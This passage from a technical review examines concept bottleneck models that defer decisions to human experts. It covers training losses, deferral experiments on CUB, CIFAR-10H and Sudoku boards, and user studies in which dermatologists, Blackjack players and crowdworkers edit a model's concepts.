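where j runs over the ordinary answers. The first part always rewards the true answer. The second part rewards handing over when the person was right, and rewards answering without her when she was wrong.

These terms give the break-even rule again. For cases of one kind, the average loss is lowest when the output for each ordinary answer j is proportional to pⱼ + λ(1 − a), where pⱼ is the probability that j is true, and the output for "hand over" is proportional to (1 − λ)a. "Hand over" has the largest output when (1 − λ)a > p + λ(1 − a), which simplifies to a − λ > p. The table shows the outputs for a wing that is black with probability 70% and a birdwatcher who is right 80% of the time.

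| Fee λ | "Present" | "Absent" | "Hand over" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 17% | 43% | The birdwatcher answers |
| 0.15 | 42% | 19% | 39% | The detector answers "present" |

In this form, the 40% for "present" is no longer the probability that the wing is black, so anyone reading the scores has to convert them first. In their experiments, Pugnana and colleagues used a variant, the asymmetric softmax, which other researchers had designed to keep such probabilities calibrated.

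### What the consistency theorem guarantees

A surrogate loss is consistent if whatever minimises it also minimises the original loss. Pugnana and colleagues prove that their loss, summed over all the concepts and the label, is consistent. The proof requires each concept's part of the model and the label predictor to have separate parameters, which rules out joint training and the usual design in which all concept detectors share most of one network. As a workaround, they train a shared image encoder, freeze it, and then train separate small detectors on its output. In *Paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025*, a note on the conference paper, Pugnana (2025) adds that the result assumes independent concepts.

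The theorem describes the best possible model, and a network trained on limited data may be far from it. The original loss also counts errors on every concept, including those that don't affect the label. In the earlier crow example, with an 80%-accurate birdwatcher and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the model should ask about any concept on which it is less than 75% confident. Like the uncertainty trigger, it would ask about the tail, where it is 50% confident. It would not ask about the wing, where it is 80% confident, although only the answer about the wing could change the predicted species.

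As in a standard CBM, an expert's answer about one concept also doesn't change the model's predictions for related concepts. The label predictor trains on the recorded concept values, so it learns how reliable it is when every concept is right. In use, some of the values it receives are wrong, so it may name a species when it should have left the decision to the expert.

The penalty for asking questions, λ, doesn't limit how many the model can ask about a photograph. Because λ is part of the training loss, a developer who wants an average of five questions per photograph has to train models with several values of λ and see which comes closest.

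### Deferral with perfect and fallible experts

Pugnana and colleagues compared the full model with versions that could hand over only concepts or only the label. They also compared it with a standard CBM and an ordinary network, with and without the option to hand over its label. The figures below come from the preprint.

The first dataset was synthetic, with simulated experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. When the expert was perfect and the fee was below 0.05, the model left every label to the expert and reached 100% accuracy. Coverage, the share of predictions that the model makes itself, rose with the fee. At a fee of 0.05, the deferring CBM made 30% of the label predictions and the deferring ordinary network made 6%. At 0.15, they made 83% and 55%. Accuracy fell as coverage rose but stayed above that of the standard CBM.

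Under this rule, the model should ask less often when the expert is less accurate. At a fee of 0.05, it should ask an 80%-accurate expert when its confidence is below 75%, but a 60%-accurate expert only when its confidence is below 55%. At a fee of 0.1, it should never ask the 60%-accurate expert a yes-or-no question, because the likelier of two answers is right at least half the time. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferral raised accuracy only when the person was better than the model.

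The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, consists of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles that people labeled. The researchers added 16 concepts that describe broad categories and cannot be used to distinguish a deer from a cat. No one had recorded people's answers about these concepts, so the simulated person always answered correctly.

| What the model could hand over | Label accuracy at the lowest fees |
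|---|---|
| Concepts and label | 98.4% |
| Label only, ordinary network | 94.7% |
| Label only, CBM | 91.9% |
| Concepts only | 90.7% |

With no penalty for deferring, the full model still made 82% of the label predictions itself. Deferring the label to a person helps here because the concept list is incomplete. But the deferring CBM had an advantage over the ordinary network in this comparison, because it had access to perfect concept answers as well as people's fallible labels. At a penalty of 0.5, the order reversed, with the ordinary network at 87.8% and the deferring CBM at 82.9%.

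### Fallible concept answers on CUB

Of the two photographic datasets, only CUB had concept answers that could be wrong. The researchers generated these answers at random from the certainty marks left by CUB's crowdworkers, and assumed that the person always named the species correctly. The preprint's caption for these results describes the reverse, a person who is perfect on concepts and fallible on species. But at fees up to 0.05, the person named nearly every bird and label accuracy was close to 100%, which would be impossible if she often got the species wrong. The CIFAR-10H caption has the opposite mistake, so the two captions were probably swapped.

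When experts could give wrong answers about concepts, handing concepts over to them brought no advantage. The full model was about as accurate as the version that could hand over only the label. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, which leaves an average of between five and six wrong values among the 112 concepts for each photograph.

The test favored asking about the species over asking about concepts. Each question cost the same, so asking about five concepts cost five times as much as asking for the species. Answers about the species were also always right, while answers about concepts could be wrong. Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge that concepts should be cheaper to provide than labels and leave unequal fees to future work. Concept questions are most useful when the person answering can see a bird's features but can't name the species, and this experiment did not include such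 a person.

The label predictor also handed over far more labels than the ideal rule suggests. CUB's recorded concepts nearly identify the species, so an ideal label predictor trained on them would be almost certain of its answers and hand over very few labels at a fee of 0.05. The trained one handed over nearly all of them at that fee and about a quarter at 0.10. Pugnana and colleagues warn that a model can learn too little of the task when the person is much better at it, and they added the fee partly to prevent this.

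In the preprint's abstract, Pugnana and colleagues write that the model achieves high accuracy "at the cost of deferring more to humans". In the conference version, they write that it does so "by deferring only when needed". The CUB results support the newer wording only when the penalty for deferring is high enough, and finding such a penalty takes trial and error.

A photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow illustrates the result the researchers hope for. With the penalty for asking set at 0.1, the model asked a simulated expert about 5 of the 112 concepts. Grass partly covers the bird's underparts, its bill is not clearly cone-shaped, and its back is barely visible. Some of the expert's answers were wrong, but the concept detector would also have got some of the five wrong. The answers changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one. Correcting all 112 concepts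 perfectly would have produced the same prediction with more confidence.

This list shows users which features the model was uncertain about, which an ordinary deferring network doesn't do. However, the grass would also obstruct the view of a person looking at the same photograph. The sparrow is only an illustration in the paper, and such questions did not help on average across the test photographs.

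### DeCoDe: combining the model's label with the person's

A deferring CBM uses either the model's answer or the person's and discards the other, although the earlier arithmetic showed that combining two fallible answers can be more accurate than either alone. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds combining the answers as a third option. The system first estimates the concepts. A small network then uses the concept scores to select the model's label, the person's label, or a combination that another network computes from both.

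DeCoDe uses concepts to decide who answers, and the person supplies a label without being asked about concepts. Users can also edit concepts, but He and colleagues demonstrate this separately with a few examples. The experiments therefore test whether concept scores can show when to involve a person. They provide no evidence about concept corrections when people make mistakes.

The training loss adds a fee proportional to

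P(combination) + P(person alone),

the selector's probabilities for the two options that need a person. Both cost the same, since each takes one answer from her. No dataset records which option is best for each case, so He and colleagues derive a target from who was right:

- If the model was right, the target is the model alone.
- If the model was wrong and the person was right, the target is the person alone.
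- If both were wrong, the target is the combination.

This rule trains the selector to combine the two answers exactly when neither is correct. A softer version spreads the target over all three options, and a separate loss term rewards a correct final label, which can train the combining network to use both answers better. Even so, the rule gives little guidance for cases where each source has some useful evidence, which is where combining should help most.

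He and colleagues tested DeCoDe on CUB, Derm7pt and CelebA. They simulated people by making 10% to 50% of the labels wrong, and plotted accuracy against the share of cases with human input. DeCoDe generally did better than three older deferral methods. A version without the combination option worked reasonably well when it rarely used the person, but became less accurate as it used noisier labels more often. On CUB, the model alone was 80.9% accurate, so replacing its labels with those of someone who is wrong half the time would greatly reduce accuracy, while combining the two can keep the model's evidence.

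On CelebA, DeCoDe was the only method that kept improving as people answered more cases. The older methods levelled off or got worse. This is surprising because the model alone got 90.7% of the concepts right but only 35.3% of the labels, so even a person who is wrong on half the cases would label more accurately.

A selector that read the concepts was not always better than one that read the image. On CUB, with a simulated person who was right 70% of the time, the concept-based selector was more accurate when the person answered many cases, but an image-based one was slightly better when the person answered few, as would happen if experts were rarely available. DeCoDe was also slightly worse than one of the older methods on CUB when only 10% of the labels were wrong and the person answered few cases.

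### Abstaining and verifying a few concepts

The method in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) needs no record of the person's skill. The CBM abstains when it is unsure of the label, and a person then confirms selected concepts so that it can answer. This suits routine work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Joren, Marx and Ustun give the example of a pneumonia detector with 95% accuracy, which still needs human oversight in a hospital but may be accurate enough on the cases where it is most confident.

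For a yes-or-no label, the model abstains when the label probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. A developer can set an accuracy target, such as 99%, and widen this range until the model meets the target on the cases it answers. The developer can then compare two models at the same target by their coverage, which is the share of cases each model answers.

The earlier Sudoku test, in which a board is valid only if all 27 conditions hold, shows how a few answers can settle a case. Suppose the detector assigns a 99.9% probability to each of 25 conditions and 80% to each of the other two. If the errors are independent, the probability that the board is valid is 0.999²⁵ × 0.8², or about 62%. With τ set at 0.05, the model abstains. If a person confirms the two doubtful conditions, the probability rises to 97.5% and the model can accept the board. If she finds either one broken, the board is invalid.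 Either way, she checks at most two of the 27 conditions.

### How verification can cost more work than it saves

Skirzyński and colleagues measure the benefit of this design as

work saved = coverage − average share of concepts verified.

A board that the model hands over without any questions counts as 0, because a person has to check all of it. The other outcomes follow from the formula.

| What happens to a board | Contribution to work saved |
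|---|---|
| The model labels it without help | 1 |
| The person verifies 3 conditions and the model labels it | 0.89 |
| The person verifies 3 conditions and the model still abstains | −0.11 |
| The person verifies all 27 and the model labels it | 0 |
| The person verifies all 27 and the model still abstains | −1 |

Asking about n conditions therefore saves work on average only if the chance of settling the board is greater than n/27. That threshold is 11% for three conditions and 100% for all 27, so complete verification can never save work on a board and can easily waste it. A larger limit can still help if questioning usually stops early.

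The −1 penalty in the last row is harsh because it assumes the person starts again after checking every condition. On a Sudoku board, that person would already know the answer. The penalty is more realistic when the concepts don't determine the label, as with an incomplete concept set.

### The Sudoku results

Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, with printed starting digits, handwritten solutions and small candidate digits in some cells. They rendered each board at 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, and at 10, where it is hard to read. The table shows work saved at the 99% accuracy target, averaged over ten training runs. The last column gives coverage when the person could verify every concept on a board where the model abstained.

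| Image and model | No questions | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to all 27 | Coverage, up to all 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 pixels** | | | | | |
| Standard CBM | 79.8% | 81.0% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 88.5% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 89.5% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| Energy-based CBM | 53.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 69.3% |
| **10 pixels** | | | | | |
| Standard CBM | 58.8% | 63.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 88.5% |
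| CEM | 36.4% | 38.3% | 41.6% | 53.4% | 64.7% |
| ProbCBM | 39.6% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 26.5% | 66.3% |
| Energy-based CBM | 34.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 43.4% | 58.5% |

An ordinary network saved only 2.6% of the work at the higher resolution and 4.3% at the lower one. It had to learn the whole rule for a valid board at once, and its confidence was rarely high enough for it to answer. The concept models separately learned the conditions and how to combine them, so most of their saving came from this structure, without anyone answering a question.

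At 50 pixels, allowing up to three questions raised the average share of work saved for every model, but the gain was statistically significant only for ProbCBM and the energy-based CBM. Allowing all 27 questions instead of three raised the standard CBM's coverage from 84.0% to 88.5%, but also raised the share of work spent on verification from 2.1% to 14.0%. For ProbCBM at 10 pixels, verification without the limit took up 39.8% of the work. The averages are uncertain. The standard CBM saved 74.5% of the work with all 27 questions and 79.8% with none, but the first figure has a standard error of about 12 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

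The extra questions were wasted mostly on invalid boards that broke only a few conditions. One broken condition makes a board invalid, but the label predictors had not learned this exactly. If a predictor adds up weighted concepts, a board that meets 26 of the 27 conditions looks almost valid. In the standard CBM, ProbCBM and the energy-based CBM, 38% to 49% of the boards on which the model abstained remained unsettled after a person verified every concept. The CEM's label predictor was more certain about such boards, and the CEM was the only model that saved significantly more work with full verification.

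A developer who knows the rule could program it in place of the learned label predictor, and the system could then stop asking questions at the first broken condition. If nobody can write the rule down, a low limit on questions is safer. Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings to apply to document checking, where a form is valid only if every mandatory section is complete.

At 10 pixels, each condition's detector was only a few points less accurate than at 50, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. All four models saved less work as a result, and no amount of verification fully made up for the loss.

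The main experiments don't vary how reliable the person is, and a 99% target leaves little room for her mistakes. If she wrongly reports a condition as broken 1% of the time, checking three conditions on a valid board gives her about a 3% chance of rejecting it. That is three times the error rate the target allows, although it applies only to boards that needed her help. She may also make more mistakes on the 10-pixel boards if she has to read the same blurred handwriting. A developer would have to include her real answers when setting the abstention range, and so would again need records.

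### The records that deferral needs

To learn when to defer, a model needs to know where the person was right. A deferring CBM therefore needs the person's answers for every concept and for the label in every training case. He et al. trained on 4,796 CUB photographs. One birdwatcher would have to answer 537,152 concept questions about them, which would take over 100 hours even at the 0.7 seconds per concept estimated earlier. A radiologist's answers would take longer and cost far more. This is probably why most of the experts in these experiments were simulated.

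Estimates of a person's accuracy are less precise when there are fewer recorded answers. With about 250 answers on a concept, the standard error of an 80% accuracy rate is 2.5 percentage points, barely small enough to tell an 80%-accurate person from a 75%-accurate one. Learning how a person's accuracy varies between clear and murky photographs takes about 250 answers for each kind.

The records also describe one person at one time. Suppose a model learns to defer to a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 0.05 for each deferral. It defers whenever its confidence is below 85%. If a colleague who is right 70% of the time takes over, the model keeps deferring on the same cases. On those where it is 80% confident, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, which is worse than if the model had answered them itself. This would continue until someone recorded the new radiologist's mistakes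 and retrained the model.

Some work on fraud detection, which faces similar problems, relaxes these requirements. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2024) object that earlier deferral methods need human predictions for every training case, treat false alarms and missed cases as equally harmful, and ignore experts' limited capacity. Their method, DeCCaF, needs only one expert's answer per case. It estimates each expert's probability of error, then assigns cases in batches to minimize the total harm from mistakes without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

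For a CBM, a method like DeCCaF could learn from whichever radiologist read each X-ray, and could count a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm. DeCCaF reduced mistakes, weighted by how serious they were, by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. But it makes whole decisions without concepts, and the nine fraud analysts in each of its test teams were also synthetic.

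## Experiments with people correcting a live model

Nearly all the experts in the deferral experiments were simulated, and a simulated expert supplies a value for every concept the researchers pick. A person using a live model sees its concepts and label, can choose whether to change a concept, and gives a final answer that may differ from the model's. A few experiments record what people choose.

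### Model accuracy and team accuracy

Simulations measure the model's label accuracy after a correction. When a person makes the final decision, the accuracy of that decision matters more, and it can stay the same while the model improves. For example, a birdwatcher might correct a concept, see the model switch to the right species, and still choose the wrong one.

Suppose there are two possible labels and the model is right with probability m. If the person accepts a right label with probability a and rejects a wrong one with probability r, team accuracy is

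m × a + (1 − m) × r.

Raising m therefore changes team accuracy by a − r times the increase in m. This factor is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who always accepts its label.

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) measured both probabilities in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*. Their bird classifier compares patches of a photograph with patches of training photographs, and users can choose which patches it compares. It is not a CBM, but as with correcting concepts, users change something, see the new label, and then decide. Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions to accept or reject the model's original label, which was right half the time.

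When participants could not steer the model, they accepted 85% of its right labels and rejected 60% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a 10-point rise in model accuracy would add only 2.5 points to team accuracy. Steering made almost no difference, with 73.57% of decisions right compared with 72.68% without it. Even when steering changed a wrong label to the right one, participants accepted the original wrong label 35% of the time. Steering could also make participants doubt a right label. They accepted 91% of the right labels that stayed the same after steering but only 75% of those that changed, perhaps partly because labels change more easily on difficult photographs.

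### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people could edit a CBM's concepts while making decisions with it. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten SkinCon photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model used 22 concepts and classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. Participants saw the model's label and concepts, and could change any concept with a slider from 0 to 1, which updated the label. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced the model.

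In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. They played the first game alone, and in the other 14 a model suggested moves. The model's concepts described the cards on the table, such as the total of the player's hand. A move counted as right if a published strategy guide recommended it, regardless of who won.

The researchers used two Blackjack models. The accurate one got 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves right on test data. They trained the other on cards whose aces and sevens had an unfamiliar design, so on ordinary cards it got 96.4% of concepts right but only 81.3% of moves. For each model, one group of 13 players saw only the suggested move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could edit the concepts, and a fourth could edit them and also saw saliency maps.

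### Many edits are experiments

Seven of the 12 dermatology participants made 93 edits, spread over 32 of their 120 diagnoses. In the Blackjack experiment, 23 of the 52 players who could edit concepts made 243 edits.

People sometimes edit a concept even when they don't think the model is wrong. A Blackjack player might change the dealer's card to see what the model would then recommend. Furby and colleagues count an edit as an error correction if the person changes a concept only once and moves it close to 0 or 1, and they treat all other edits as exploration or uncertainty. By this rule, 45 of the 93 skin edits and 160 of the 243 Blackjack edits were not error corrections. Blackjack players moved concepts back to near their original values 60 times. In the dermatology group with saliency maps, none of the 11 edits was an error correction.

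The Blackjack players did notice the model's mistakes. Those using the less accurate model made 72 of the 83 error corrections. Over time, players less often edited concepts that the model had predicted correctly, but they still made about two edits per move when concepts were wrong. This suggests that they learned how the model worked and concentrated on its errors.

### Better concepts without better labels

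Edits generally improved or maintained concept accuracy in the skin experiment and with the less accurate Blackjack model. With the accurate Blackjack model, edits made the concepts marked "present" less reliable, as we would expect if people were trying out values they didn't believe were correct.

People's edits mostly did not improve the model's label accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell in the skin experiment, and it fell with the accurate Blackjack model, which had almost no errors to correct. Only the less accurate Blackjack model matched or exceeded its original accuracy after the edits. Only 14 of the 93 skin edits and 29 of the 243 Blackjack edits changed the label.

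Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the models rely on different concepts. A Blackjack player whose strategy differs from the model's may edit concepts that have little influence on the model's move. The incomplete concept list is another likely cause on skin images, since even perfect corrections left many errors in Shin and colleagues' SkinCon test. The measurements also include values that people entered only to test the model, which complicates the results.

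### Team accuracy did not clearly rise

Dermatology participants who edited at least one concept gave the right diagnosis 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who never edited (p = 0.46). Accuracy was 81.7% with saliency maps and 75.0% without them (p = 0.09). Two groups of six people are too small to establish whether editing concepts or seeing saliency maps affects accuracy.

The design also lacks the comparisons needed to show what editing adds. Every dermatology participant saw the model's label and concepts and could edit the concepts. No group worked alone, saw only the label, or saw the concepts without being able to edit them. The participants' overall accuracy was 78.3%, higher than the model's 70%, but they might have done just as well without the model.

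The Blackjack experiment had more comparison groups. The table shows the percentage of moves that were right, averaged over players.

| What players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Editable concepts, players who never edited | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Editable concepts, players who edited | 83.8 | 84.3 |
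| Editable concepts and saliency maps, never edited | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, edited | 83.4 | 86.6 |

Showing players the concepts raised their accuracy compared with showing them only the move (p = 0.042). That p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect a change in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Players who edited were not significantly more accurate than those who could have edited but didn't (p = 0.195), or than the groups without editing (p = 0.27).

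With the less accurate model, players who edited did better than those who chose not to, but they may have been more careful or experienced. It is fairer to compare everyone who could edit with the players who could only read the concepts. With the accurate model and no saliency maps, both editors and non-editors did worse than the players who could only read. The option to edit therefore didn't help in that group, although 13 players are too few to show that it did harm.

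Participants got 74.4% of moves right in the game they played alone. This is only a rough baseline, because they always played that game first and some of their later improvement may be due to practice.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) addressed many of these gaps in two studies with a total of 705 participants. Each study had four groups of 85 to 95 people, each with a different level of support. One group worked alone, another saw the model's label, a third also saw its concepts, and a fourth could edit those concepts.

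In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts described the message's content, such as time pressure or a request to reply. In the second, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a white throat or a striped chest. Both models used six concepts. Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model had mislabelled, and received no feedback on their answers.

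The concepts appeared as boxes, blue for "present" and grey for "absent". A click moved a concept all the way to the opposite value, and a second click restored the original. Participants could therefore contradict the detector but couldn't strengthen a weak value that was correct. They also couldn't see how strong each value was, although the label depended on it.

| Team accuracy | No support | Label only | Read-only concepts | Editable concepts |
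|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

For emails, people did significantly better with each of the three kinds of support than alone (p = 0.043 for labels, p < 0.001 for read-only concepts and p = 0.002 for editable concepts). For sparrows, they did significantly better than alone with read-only concepts (p = 0.016) and editable concepts (p = 0.005), but not with labels (p = 0.512). In both studies, teams with concepts were slightly more accurate than the model alone, which scored 80% on the same items.

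Most of the improvement came before people could edit the concepts. Making the concepts editable added nothing to accuracy for emails and 1 point for sparrows, and neither difference was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For sparrows, editing could have raised or lowered accuracy by roughly 6 points.

The sparrow study may understate the benefit of support compared with working alone. The researchers excluded 196 people for failing attention checks, 130 of them from the group without support, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive. To fill the groups, the researchers also assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of randomising them, but analysing only the first 400 recruits gave the same results.

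### People who never edit

In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, about a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). The instructions had asked them to adjust any features they disagreed with. In Furby and colleagues' experiments, 5 of the 12 dermatology participants and 29 of the 52 Blackjack players also never edited a concept.

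The case for editing in the sparrow study depends on whether these people are included in the analysis. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049) but still not significantly above accuracy with read-only concepts (p = 0.71).

This exclusion makes the groups less comparable. Judging by the figures, the people who never edited were right about 77% of the time. Excluding them removes less accurate people from one group but leaves similar people in the others. Some of those excluded may have lacked motivation and would have been less accurate whatever the screen showed.

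Bogani and colleagues acknowledge possible self-selection but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding non-editors made no comparable difference for emails. Results in their supplement weaken this argument. For sparrows, the odds of a right answer were 1.39 times those in the label-only group with non-editors included, and 1.89 times with them excluded. For emails, the ratio also rose, from 1.15 to 1.41, although the email result didn't reach significance.

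Comparing each person's edited and unedited items gives better evidence. Participants were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they made an edit and 79% of the others (p < 0.001). The difference remained among people who edited at least once, so it isn't just a difference between careful and careless participants. But people still chose which sparrows to edit, and may have chosen those whose features they could see most clearly. For emails, accuracy did not differ significantly (82% with edits and 83% without).

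### Do edits repair more concepts than they break?

Participants were more likely to change a concept when it was wrong, but they also changed some that were right. In the email study, they changed 22% of wrong concepts and 9% of right ones. If a share w of concepts is wrong at the start, edits repair 0.22 × w and break 0.09 × (1 − w). They improve concept accuracy only if

w > 0.09 / (0.22 + 0.09),

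or about 29%. For sparrows, participants changed 33% of wrong concepts and 5% of right ones, which lowers the limit to about 13%. This is the break-even rule again, with people choosing where to intervene.

The supplement gives enough information to estimate the detectors' error rates on test data. The table applies the editing rates to them.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate above which edits help | 29% | 13% |
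| Detector's error rate | 10% | 38% |
| Concepts repaired, per 1,000 | 22 | 125 |
| Concepts broken, per 1,000 | 81 | 31 |
| Error rate after editing | 16% | 29% |

By this estimate, people made the email concepts less accurate and the sparrow concepts more accurate. The email participants were better than chance at finding mistakes, but nine in ten concepts were already right, so even a low rate of mistaken edits added more errors than the participants fixed.

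The researchers deliberately included more of the model's mistakes in the studies than a random sample of the test data would contain. Email participants made an average of 6.87 edits over 60 concepts, or about 11%. If each edit was to a different concept, that average and the two editing rates imply that about 19% of the concepts shown were wrong, which is above 10% but below 29%. The same calculation for sparrows gives about 39%, close to the rate on the test data.

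Exploratory edits make the balance of good and bad edits look worse than it was. Bogani and colleagues count a concept as edited if a participant changed it at least once, even if the participant then changed it back. If people changed 4% of wrong concepts and 4% of right ones only to experiment, then without those edits email participants would have changed 18% of wrong concepts and 5% of right ones. The limit would then fall from 29% to about 22%.

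The larger uncertainty is about which concepts were really wrong. Language models produced the email concept labels, guided by experts' annotations of a smaller set. When two of the researchers labelled the study's emails independently, they agreed on only 74% of the concepts. This implies that their average error rate was at least 13%, above the detector's estimated 10%. Some of the edits that "broke" an email concept may therefore have been reasonable judgements about an ambiguous message.

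For sparrows, the two researchers agreed 90% of the time, but the dataset's labels describe the species, not the individual bird. In photographs the model had labelled correctly, the researchers themselves found at most two wrong concepts out of six. The true error rate may therefore be well below 38%, though the limit of 13% is less than one wrong concept per photograph. The researchers had also renamed "brown crown" as "crested head" and defined it for participants as a raised tuft of feathers, so participants who looked for a tuft were judging a different feature from the one the detector had learned.

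### How much room there was to improve the label

The effect of an edit also depends on how the label predictor uses it. The email model labeled 92.3% of test emails correctly with the detector's concepts and 93% with every concept set to its recorded value, so even perfect correction would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. For sparrows, the same change raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, so a careful editor could have repaired every wrong label.

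Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most useful when people find the task hard, the concepts are easy to identify, and users are willing to edit. Their two tasks are consistent with this, but the sparrow task also had far more concept errors to fix and far more room to improve the label. Because the tasks differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The researchers note that they didn't systematically vary the detector's accuracy. They also report the team's accuracy but not how often the model's label was right after people's edits, so it isn't clear whether edits helped by improving the label or by making people think harder about the bird.

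Some design choices made the participants' job easier or harder than it would be in practice. The researchers used only sparrow photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was visible, which avoids the hidden-wing problem in CUB. They removed senders' addresses from the emails because an address can reveal fraud without help from the concepts. An office worker checking a real email would have that clue, and could have information about the sender that the model lacks.

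### Trust and over-reliance

A person may follow the model when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Editing could reduce both mistakes by showing the person why the model predicted its label, but the evidence is mixed.

Most of the benefit in the sparrow study came from items the model had labelled correctly. On these, accuracy was 74% without support and 89% with editable concepts. On the items it had labelled incorrectly, the published averages imply that accuracy was roughly 69% without support, 55% with the model's label and 50% with read-only concepts. The reported accuracy with editable concepts was 60%. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the pattern suggests that people trusted some wrong labels they would otherwise have rejected, and that editing may have reduced this effect.

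The pattern was different for emails, where people who saw read-only concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). People may find it easier to question a displayed concept such as "time pressure" in a familiar kind of message than a feature of an unfamiliar bird.

In Furby and colleagues' skin experiment, participants agreed with the model's original label 77.5% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time, so they must have accepted at least a quarter of its wrong labels. They agreed with the original label 81.8% of the time when they made no edits and 65.6% of the time when they did. The researchers take this as a sign that editing helped people judge the model's reliability. But participants may have made edits because they already disagreed with the label.

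Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the Blackjack moves where they edited its concepts and 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues warn that the higher agreement may reflect over-trust, because greater agreement brought greater accuracy only with the less accurate model. The measure also inflates agreement when players edit, because it counts a player as agreeing if her move matched any label the model showed, and each edit could produce another label. A player could also adjust the concepts until the model recommended the move she already preferred.

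Bogani and colleagues asked participants directly about trust and found no overall difference between the groups that had support. However, people who edited agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, with median ratings of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows on a seven-point scale. This was one of eight questions, and people who noticed more mistakes may have been more likely to edit. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) offers some support for a causal effect, since asking people for feedback on a simulated face detector lowered their trust in it and their impression of its accuracy.

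Seeing wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people with read-only concepts tended to follow correct labels less often as the number of wrong concepts increased, while people who could edit the concepts did not. The two trends differed (p = 0.042), though neither was clearly different from zero. If the effect is real, letting people fix wrong concepts makes them less likely to reject correct labels, a benefit that simulations can't measure.

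Higher confidence did not always come with higher accuracy in these experiments. Sparrow participants who could edit concepts were both more confident and more accurate than those working alone. But in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, an interactive system raised confidence (p = 0.018) without significantly improving diagnostic accuracy. The system let clinicians examine the evidence behind its suggestions, but it was not shown to be a CBM.

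### Which concepts people choose

When people decide which concepts to edit, they replace the intervention policy. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people's choices suit a model. Thirty participants each looked at 30 CUB photographs and selected the concept groups they thought relevant to identifying the species. A model then predicted each species from only the selected groups, using its own scores for those concepts.

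The model was less accurate with people's selections than with randomly chosen groups, whatever the number of groups. People often selected shape and bill length, which the model's own selection method rarely prioritised. They seldom chose the colour of the nape or the underside of the tail, and some said such terms were hard to understand. Selections also varied widely between people who saw the same photograph.

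The participants were not correcting anything, and a feature that is uninformative for the model may still help a person recognise a bird. Still, the result may help explain why better concepts did not always improve the label in Furby and colleagues' experiments. An interface could combine the two approaches by highlighting the concepts most likely to change the label and letting the person ignore them. None of these experiments tested such an interface.

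People's edits have been more successful in recommendation, where the user is the authority on what counts as a good result. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier system, inspired by CBMs, that recommended research papers from an editable list of a user's interests. When 20 computer scientists tried it, editing the list improved their recommendations by 20–47%. However, they also got large improvements from a simpler system that only let them remove papers from their history, and the two gains did not differ significantly.

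In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra ask experts to identify concepts that the model should not use at all, such as a misleading background, and then retrain the model to rely on them less. This worked better than earlier retraining methods in tests with both real and automated feedback. Each judgement affects every later case, so the expert doesn't have to check each image, but this doesn't help when the model misjudges a legitimate concept in a particular photograph.

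### Clinical use and deployment

Searches of PubMed and preprints, but not trial registries, found no clinical trial in which clinicians edited a CBM's concepts. The closest evidence is Furby and colleagues' skin experiment, whose 12 participants worked without patient histories or the high-quality images they might have in a clinic.

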